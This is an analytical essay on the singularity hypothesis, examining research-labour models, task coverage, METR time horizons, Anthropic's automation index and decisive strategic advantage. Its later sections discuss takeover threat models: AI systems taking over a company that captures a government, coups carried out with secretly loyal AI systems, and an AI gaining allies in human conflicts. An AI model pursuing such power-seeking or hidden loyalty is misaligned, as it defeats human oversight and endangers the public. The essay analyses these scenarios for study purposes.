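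This weakens the claim of infinite growth much more than the claim of dangerous growth. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite, and he warns that AI research ten times as fast as today's could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, which would be a useful addition to measures of research speed because they are lengths of time and can be measured without a scale of capability.

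Ord also considers what happens if A stands for intelligence instead of efficiency. Some claims about A's growth still hold after this change and others don't. If A reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so there is a vertical asymptote on either scale. But the choice of scale affects whether growth is faster than exponential. Suppose A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the month after, and so on. A grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

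Progress that goes to infinity on one measure cannot do so on a measure that has a maximum. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between its mistakes may approach infinity, while the percentage of answers it gets right approaches 100. Ord calls such an infinity an artefact of the measure. He makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which could become infinite for a system that did every task in the test perfectly but still learned less efficiently than a person.

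### A labour explosion or an intelligence explosion?

Efficiency avoids these measurement problems, but greater efficiency doesn't make AI more intelligent. Ord says that the model describes "a *labour explosion*", in which a company has more and more AI researchers who are no better than before. He calls it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine both approaches. But the bound depends on the model's other assumptions, and actual growth could be slower than predicted if, for example, experiments or duplicated work hold back the loop.

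The model also measures all research labour in the same unit, so enough weaker researchers can always make up for a shortage of good ones. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He therefore separates efficiency, which provides more AI workers, from capability, which determines which tasks they can do. In his model, no amount of one can make up for a lack of the other.

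Defenders of the standard approach can reply that AI researchers would be copies of a good researcher, not of a first-year student. Suppose a company could either make a hundred copies of Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI laboratory, or hire a hundred more engineers. The copies would begin with the same ideas and training, but like anyone, they could retrain and develop new ideas. The new hires would come from a limited pool of talent, so each would on average be worse than the last. On this view, doubling the number of copies could roughly double the effective labour.

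Critics accept this for the first few copies, but argue that a large company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement between people with different backgrounds. They add that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't make the ideas five times as good. Defenders answer that the copies would work on different problems at the same time instead of repeating the same one.

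The model can account for the objection that copies tend to think alike. If they do, they duplicate more of one another's work, which lowers λ, and the question becomes by how much. Adjusting λ doesn't address Tadepalli's objection. If no number of first-year students could have developed the GPT models, then no value of λ is right, because the students' labour can't be converted into Radford's at any rate.

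Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point on the Epoch index is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of a model. At that rate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimate relies on an earlier study of how far computing power used to run a model can replace computing power used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues say that the estimate is out of date and combines studies with different tasks and models. It also assumes that enough weaker copies can always match a stronger one, which Tadepalli denies.

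In this framework, the research effort gained from one more point depends on the conversion rate and on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. The same estimate suggests that for the loop to sustain itself, which takes a gain of 15 percent a point, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the higher conversion rate is right, and all of it if the lower one is. There is almost no public data on the actual share.

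Chalmers's example of a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in a second is the best case for thinking that quantity could be enough, because the being needs no ideas that the project's scientists couldn't have had. In his reply to Hutter, Chalmers agrees that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't easy to draw. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

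But the project's scientists did build the bomb. Speeding up a group that could never have built it would only have made that group fail sooner.

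## Can the share of tasks that AI performs replace a measure of intelligence?

A count of AI researchers leaves out which tasks they can do. Task coverage addresses this by measuring the share of a defined set of tasks that AI can do to a given standard. If coverage replaces intelligence, the singularity hypothesis becomes the claim that AI will take over human work at an accelerating pace, from a small part to all of it, because AI research is part of that work.

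### From 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) uses task coverage to define AI takeoff as the period from the first AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the first that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything people could do remotely or with their brains, so parts of a plumber's job count. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means they could also run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task.

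Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point "fairly arbitrary". At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach the threshold, and at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. The world produces about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to workers, so a fifth of their work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he inferred that AI could then readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

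His claim is about two thresholds and the time between them. It does not depend on a scale of intelligence, because relabelling the levels of AI ability would not change when either threshold is reached.

To estimate that time, Davidson asks how much more computing power developers would need to train AI that can do everything than to train AI that can do the first 20 percent of tasks, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years if people do all the research, and about 5 years if AI helps, because of the feedback loop. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs brings the median to about 3 years. That is also his best guess, with a 10 percent chance of less than four months and a 10 percent chance of more than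 20 years.

### A list, weights and a pass mark

Measuring coverage requires choosing a list of tasks, a weight for each and a standard for success. Davidson concedes that the share would be hard to measure in practice, that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and that the answer depends on how much the AI costs to run.

The weights are a problem because automation changes prices. Suppose $20 of every $100 spent on cognitive work goes to one task, and AI takes it over and cuts its price by 90 percent. At the new prices, the task accounts for $2 of every $82, or 2.4 percent. Updating the weights each year would therefore shrink AI's share because AI had made the task cheaper. Davidson avoids this by keeping the 2020 weights, but these give no weight to work invented since, such as supervising AI agents.

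The share of tasks AI covers depends just as much on the pass mark, the success rate at which a task counts as covered. Suppose AI succeeds 90 percent of the time on tasks that make up 60 percent of a job, and 50 percent of the time on the rest. If the pass mark is 50 percent, AI covers the whole job. If it is 80 percent, AI covers 60 percent of the job, and if it is 95 percent, none. Anthropic avoids a pass mark in its January 2026 Economic Index report by weighting each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance in the occupation. By that method, the same job scores 74 percent. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude does well across large parts of some jobs, such as data entry, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

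These choices are arbitrary, but people can write them down in advance. Two people with the same facts should then get the same share, whereas they couldn't agree in this way about intelligence.

Some forecasters avoid these choices by predicting when AI will reach a milestone instead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, which they now describe as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

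This milestone needs no list of tasks and no weights, because the company weighs the tasks itself when it decides whom to keep. OpenAI's question about headcount is a weaker version of the same test. Its researchers would have given up 40 percent of their team to keep their agents, and at the milestone they would give up all of it. But nobody actually has to make this choice, so the evidence is still opinion.

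### The last tenth of the work

Coverage cannot grow by orders of magnitude. Going from 20 to 100 percent is a fivefold rise, and there is nothing above 100. The speed of the work has no such limit. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them in no time. Ten hours remain, so the project goes ten times as fast. If AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

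1/(1 − f)

If AI does its share s times as fast as people instead of instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s).

| Share of working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent looks like a small final step in the left-hand column, but it is a tenfold gain in the middle one. The formula is the same one that turned McDermott's stalled series into one that doubles, with 1 + f in place of x. In that case the labels were arbitrary, and nobody could say which series was the real one. Here the left-hand column measures the hours that people no longer work, and the middle one measures how many times sooner the work ends. The hypothesis is about pace, so the speed-up is the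 more relevant measure.

When AI speeds up AI research, the effect of rising task coverage depends heavily on how fast AI does its tasks. Suppose that every amount of research that would have taken a year at the old pace halves the share of AI research that people still do. Each halving removes fewer percentage points than the last but comes sooner. If AI's part takes no time, these two effects cancel exactly, and AI's share rises steadily by about 6 percentage points a month. It goes from 50 to 100 percent in under nine months, at which point the speed-up is infinite. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up levels off at 10 and AI's share never reaches 100 percent. The halving assumption is generous, since the last tasks may be the hardest.

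Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against the hypothesis. Bottlenecks are another of his five reasons for doubting it, and he credits this version of the argument to a 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. He gives the example of an algorithm with several parts, such as searching and storing, some of which nobody can speed up. Better hardware also depends on mining materials, building factories and supplying energy, and he doesn't think all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He concludes that even one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

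The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that a bottleneck limits how fast research can go and that the limit depends on the bottleneck's size. If AI cannot do 1 percent of the work, research can still go up to a hundred times as fast, which is more than enough for a century of progress in a decade. As Thorstad argues, unlimited growth requires the share AI cannot do to shrink to zero.

Today's speed-ups are too small to show whether the tasks left to humans put a ceiling on research speed. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's research go about 1.7 times as fast, and a company can reach that speed when AI has taken over only about 40 percent of the working time. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. That is some evidence against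 a ceiling close to 2, but a company at 1.7 might not yet notice a ceiling at 10.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real research may not meet. It measures the automated share by time rather than by number of tasks, so if nine tasks take an hour each and a tenth takes 91 hours, automating the nine short tasks makes the project only 1.1 times as fast. It assumes that tasks are done one after another. If two equal halves of a project run side by side, automating one of them saves no time. And if AI takes over the jobs of nine specialists on a team of ten, the team speeds up tenfold only if those nine can help the tenth.

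Automation can also create work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. These effects, along with a shortage of computing power for experiments, push the real speed-up below 1/(1 − f). Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI can also change the list of tasks, which has the opposite effect.

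### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, a related measure, is based on the length of the tasks AI can do instead of their number. The January 2026 version uses 228 automatically scored software tasks. Professional engineers typically make about four attempts in total at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For the 29 percent of tasks without valid measurements, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI system then tries the tasks repeatedly, and METR records whether it succeeds, not how long it takes.

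METR then fits a curve for each system that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the system's ability and β how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The system then succeeds on 29 percent of two-hour tasks, and it reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

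Minutes form a ratio scale, so "the horizon has doubled" has a fixed meaning. But the horizon measures how long people take over the tasks, and doubling it need not double the AI's ability. If every system has the same β, an assumption that fits METR's data better than letting β vary, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to α. Exponential growth in minutes is then linear growth in ability as the curve measures it, just as equal gains in chess rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. Nor does α settle what "twice as able" means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that one can shift and stretch the difficulty scale freely without changing the fit, which makes it an interval scale, like Celsius.

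They also found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

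When METR's chart first appeared, Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans at all. Nguyen and Fithian found that, apart from that flat stretch, human time predicts quite well which tasks AI will fail, which partly answers his objection.

The measured pace of growth depends on the starting point. In January, METR published doubling times for its old set of 170 tasks and its new set of 228.

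| Starting point | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The 197-day figure combines new estimates with old ones, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. Accelerating growth would produce a doubling time that shrinks as the starting point moves forward. But METR's revision of its tests lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the trend without any change in the models. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. It says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The leading models also crossed the flat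 stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the faster growth may have occurred because progress was easier there.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people were too slow by the same factor on every task, every time horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling times wouldn't change. But errors that grow with task length would change the doubling times, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

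Later models have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

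We can convert an AI's horizon into coverage if we know how long the tasks in a job take. Suppose researchers spend an eighth of their time on tasks of each of these lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours. Suppose also that AI instantly does every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

| Time horizon | Share of working time covered | Highest speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 1.1 |
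| 4 hours | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| 16 hours | 62.5% | 2.7 |
| 64 hours | 87.5% | 8 |
| 128 hours | 100% | no limit |

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, coverage rises in a straight line and the speed-up grows hyperbolically. So an ordinary exponential trend on METR's chart could be enough for an explosion in speed. But at a 50 percent horizon, AI still fails half the tasks of that length, and real work is messier than METR's tests. Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's own research tasks, which widened between June and October 2026.

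### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company's R&D Automation Index rates work on an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and Anthropic found no work at AL5.

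The levels form an ordinal scale, so Anthropic is right to report the share of work at each level or above instead of averaging the numbers. The share rose more than 26-fold in six months, but it cannot rise even fourfold again because it cannot exceed 100%.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings may therefore miss work that leaves little written trace, and outsiders can't check them. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) adds that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

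Even an accurate figure for AI's share of tasks could mislead, because AI can increase the total number of tasks. Suppose a team does 100 pieces of work and Claude leads one of them. If Claude then takes on 34 extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, it leads 35 pieces out of 134, or 26 percent, while people do exactly as much as before. Some of the rise at Anthropic may come from extra work like this, such as programs its researchers once wouldn't have bothered to write.

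The index doesn't convert into a speed-up either. If Claude's 26 percent took no time, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.35. People spend time supervising that work, which lowers the figure, but they save time on the much larger share where Claude collaborates.

### Uneven abilities

A single total also doesn't show which tasks AI can do. Suppose coding is half of a research team's work. Two AI systems that each do all the coding, and nothing else, each cover 50 percent of the work, and their combined coverage is also 50 percent. If one of them did the other half of the work instead, each would still cover 50 percent, but together they would cover everything.

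The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to have an uneven profile of this kind, which they call "strange intelligence". It combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes mixes insight with errors that few people would make. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and they think any way of listing and weighting all those goals and environments would be arbitrary. One model of intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score.

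The dependence on task weights goes further than the scale objection because it affects rankings as well as ratios. If two reasonable sets of weights rank the same two systems in opposite orders, there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall, and a claim about a threshold of overall intelligence does not refer to anything. Good's definition avoids this problem, because a machine that beats the best person at every intellectual activity ranks higher under any weights.

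Task coverage doesn't need arbitrary weights if it is used to answer a specific question. If the question is how fast AI research will go, the right weight for each task is the time it takes up in AI research, which is a matter of fact. But the answer then applies only to AI research. Davidson thinks AI research may be much easier to automate than the wider economy, in which case AI could be doing most AI research by the time it performs 20 percent of cognitive tasks overall.

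AI's uneven performance across the tasks of AI research matters most for how fast that research can go. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR's November update asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. These are only two tests of judgement, and models may improve at both. If people keep making the judgements while AI does the rest, the time those judgements take will limit the speed of research.

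Chilson and Schwitzgebel also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to resemble humans before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard. Relying on task coverage can lead to the same mistake, because it doesn't measure how far AI exceeds people at each task. A system that does 90 percent of tasks a thousand times better than anyone gets the same score as one that barely passes on each of them. By the time AI can do the last task, it may be far beyond people at most of the others.

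Davidson has to switch from task coverage to research speed once AI can do every cognitive task. He expects superintelligence less than a year later, because such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and algorithms already double in efficiency about once a year. He defines superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses" people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves the size of the gap as vague as Good's "far".

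## Can the hypothesis be stated as a gain in strategic power?

The hypothesis can be restated as the claim that improving AI will soon let one party, whether a country, a company or an AI system, defeat all the others. This version leaves out the size of the gap in ability between machines and people, because the gap matters mainly for what the stronger side could do with it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

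Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains it as a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough to make "complete world domination" possible. A party with this advantage might still not dominate the world, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail through bad luck.

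Bostrom ties the likelihood of such an advantage to the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and rivals will have time to copy the leader or unite against it. If it lasts months or years, he thinks either outcome is possible. The outcome depends on how the length of takeoff compares with the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and we can measure both in calendar time.

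"Could defeat all rivals combined" is a threshold claim, so relabelling the levels of AI ability doesn't affect it. A decisive advantage requires only one comparison, between the leader and everyone else together, rather than a ranking of everyone's power. Such a ranking may not be possible, since A's navy might defeat B, and B might defeat C, while C's missiles defeat A's navy.

The threshold must still specify a probability of winning, because wars are uncertain. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses chess ratings to express these odds. He suggests that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, which means about a 90 percent chance of winning, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which means a 15 percent chance by the chess formula. A party needs a lead of about 400 points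 if "decisive" means a 90 percent chance of defeating everyone, but about 1,200 if it means 99.9 percent, and a country could reach the first lead years before the second.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Quantities return when we ask how a party would get that far ahead. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and that capacity means something we can count, such as the number of AI researchers each can run. The leader's advantage is then however much capacity grows in six months:

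ratio of capacities = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capacity doubles every | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2x | 1.4x | 2x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 1 month | 8x | 64x | 4,096x |

This is why people worry about a lead in a fast-growing field that they would ignore in a slower one. With hyperbolic growth, the same lead in time becomes a larger ratio as the race goes on. On Bostrom's illustrative curve, when the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, a developer six months behind has not yet reached four times the starting level. The follower will reach the leader's current level six months later unless the leader stops it, so the leader would have to act quickly or find a way to make its advantage permanent.

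Unlike the lead in months, the ratios in the table depend on how we score ability. We can say that a company has 64 times as many AI researchers as its rival, but not that its AI is 64 times as intelligent.

### Slow takeoff and hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden explosion. He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at 10 to 100 times the speed.

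Kokotajlo thought a lead of that size was plausible because AI projects can keep secrets better than whole economies can. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. He did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, and he thought a leading company could live on investors' money without selling its discoveries. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, even in the future Christiano described.

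He later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two developers in the table are like identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows a little, and the time between them shrinks greatly.

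Suppose a leader keeps 300 ideas secret while its rival gains 100 a year, mostly from public research. The rival is three years behind. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and could close the same gap in less than four months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage also shrinks from 30 years to 3, but it is 3,000 ideas in both cases, so the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs.

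The speed-up therefore helps the leader only if it adds to the leader's private ideas faster than to public ones. Kokotajlo still thinks this could happen if, for example, 30 percent of the strategically relevant research took place inside a single company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely now than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaking won't speed up as much as technology.

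In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. That is a lead slightly below Kokotajlo's minimum of 0.3 years. The estimate compares only released models, and the strongest systems inside a company may be months ahead of anything it sells. It is also weak evidence about hoarding, because developers of open-weight models learn from research that their competitors publish.

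### From capacity to victory

Even a known ratio of capacities doesn't tell us who would win a conflict. Economists who model contests often use a formula like this one:

chance of winning = r^m/(r^m + 1)

Here r is the leader's capacity divided by its opponents', and m measures how decisive extra capacity is, from low values, where defence is easy, to high values, where a small superiority settles the outcome. The table applies the formula to a six-month lead when capacity doubles yearly (1.4x) and when it doubles monthly (64x).

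| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with 1.4x | Chance of winning with 64x | Ratio needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 52% | 74% | 6,561x |
| 1 | 59% | 98% | 9x |
| 4 | 80% | over 99.9% | 1.7x |

If m is 1, a six-month lead with monthly doublings is more than enough for a 90 percent chance of winning. If m is 1/4, the leader needs almost thirteen months at the same pace. Nobody knows the value of m for a conflict fought with advanced AI, and it probably varies with the kind of conflict. An attack on computer networks might have a high m until defenders prepare for it. Even a very large industrial advantage might not make it possible to defeat a country with nuclear missiles on submarines without unacceptable losses.

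People still disagree about how much strategic power a few atomic bombs gave the United States in 1945, when no other country had any. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and might have overrun the rest of Europe.

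Strategic power also depends on resources. Participants in the same discussion considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One participant replied that the team would not need half the world economy, since defeating the most important armies might be enough, and that it could steal resources instead of producing them. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in equipment and personnel. He therefore expected governments to seize an economically dominant company's assets more readily than the company could seize everyone else's.

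### Taking over from inside, and outgrowing everyone

Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism improved by technology, with "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting the army. AI systems would probably have taken control of the company by then. He points out that small groups often gain control of large ones. Christiano accepts that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but finds this implausible for a company. Much of their disagreement is about whether a company can acquire a state's power without having to match it.

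Since 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought have argued that AI could help a small group seize power within a country. Coups normally need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need their cooperation. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or secretly loyal to someone who helped to build them. Alternatively, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

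This route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because the AI only needs to be good enough to replace the people who might refuse to cooperate. It doesn't require a lead over other countries either. But someone would have to put AI in charge of weapons, police work or administration, and other people could notice and prevent that.

Davidson has also argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, about the current share of the United States, would have to grow threefold relative to everyone else to produce half. If it grew 10 percent a year faster, this would take between eleven and twelve years. If its economy doubled every year while the others stood still, it would take 19 months. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests that a country controlling more than half of world output could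 probably conquer the world by direct military force, and that this share is therefore an upper limit on the advantage needed.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that other countries stand still. A country growing that fast would have reasons to sell its goods and technology, and its customers would grow too. The journalist Derek Thompson describes a more worrying view, that the first country to pass the threshold for recursive self-improvement might gain a durable lead in global power. Whether that lead lasts depends on how much the leader shares and how much its rivals can copy, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model.

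### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer to talk about power, but they reach a sceptical conclusion. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI's effects depend on power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence, which it argues is not well defined as a comparison between species. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI.

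In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why recursive self-improvement wouldn't change this. An AI system has effects only after companies turn it into products, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. An AI system cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. Kapoor said in a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield real-world power.

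*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that comparing AI with "people plus AI" settles the question in advance, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. It uses chess to show what this comparison can hide. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams, which he thought would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where speed matters greatly, but deny that most important work is like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

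Forecasting and persuasion would both help anyone seeking power, so Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about them are a good test of the disagreement. The critique cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AI about a year behind the best human forecasters and projected that it would match them by mid-2027. Matching them would not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that AI won't do much better than people. On persuasion, the critique cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But people have little to lose by changing their opinion in a debate, and the prediction is about persuading them to act against their own interests.

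Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control answers fears of a machine acting alone better than it answers fears about other people. If people with AI remain in charge, some will still have much better AI than others. A government with a decisive advantage would be people acting with the help of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they worry more about people who use AI for their own ends.

Slow adoption could also make power more unequal. Hospitals may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a government or army that adopts it in two years would gain an advantage over those that take ten. The critique points out that the United States armed forces already use AI widely. Slow adoption would prevent a decisive advantage only if the leader were also slow in the areas that matter to a conflict. Producing weapons, energy and equipment does cause such delays, because even a perfectly designed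 missile has to be built in a factory.

### Power can change while the AI stays the same

A party's strategic power depends on its surroundings. Kokotajlo supposes that Germany in 1939, transported whole to 1910, could have beaten the entire world, and he rates it about 400 points above the world of 1910. But its army relied on imported fuel and materials that the suppliers of 1910 could not have provided, so it might soon have stopped working. The rating therefore applies to Germany together with its trading partners.

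The Spanish conquests in the Americas show the same problem. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers, which some participants in Grace's discussion offered as a clear case of decisive advantage. Others replied that smallpox and other diseases had weakened the empires, and that many local people had joined the Spanish because they opposed their own rulers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. That is plausible, but a machine's power would then depend partly on how divided its opponents are, which a test of the machine alone would not measure.

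Power can therefore jump while the AI stays the same. Suppose a leader cannot defeat an alliance of ten countries but could defeat any nine of them. If one country leaves the alliance, the leader immediately gains a decisive advantage, and if the country rejoins, the leader loses it. In Christiano's economic version, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly became far more important than anything else. The company's share would jump because the resources it already had became more valuable. He thinks this is unlikely, especially if people see the change coming.

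The restatement also leaves out the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. An invention that nobody else could copy for a year might give its owner a decisive advantage, even if it did nothing to improve the next generation of AI. A leader could also extend its lead through a different loop, by using its position to attract talent and investment or to lobby for rules that slow its competitors. Kokotajlo lists these effects alongside others that shorten leads, such as spies, defections and the income lost by keeping inventions secret. A dominant chipmaker or oil producer can benefit in a similar way, so such a loop wouldn't show that AI was improving itself.

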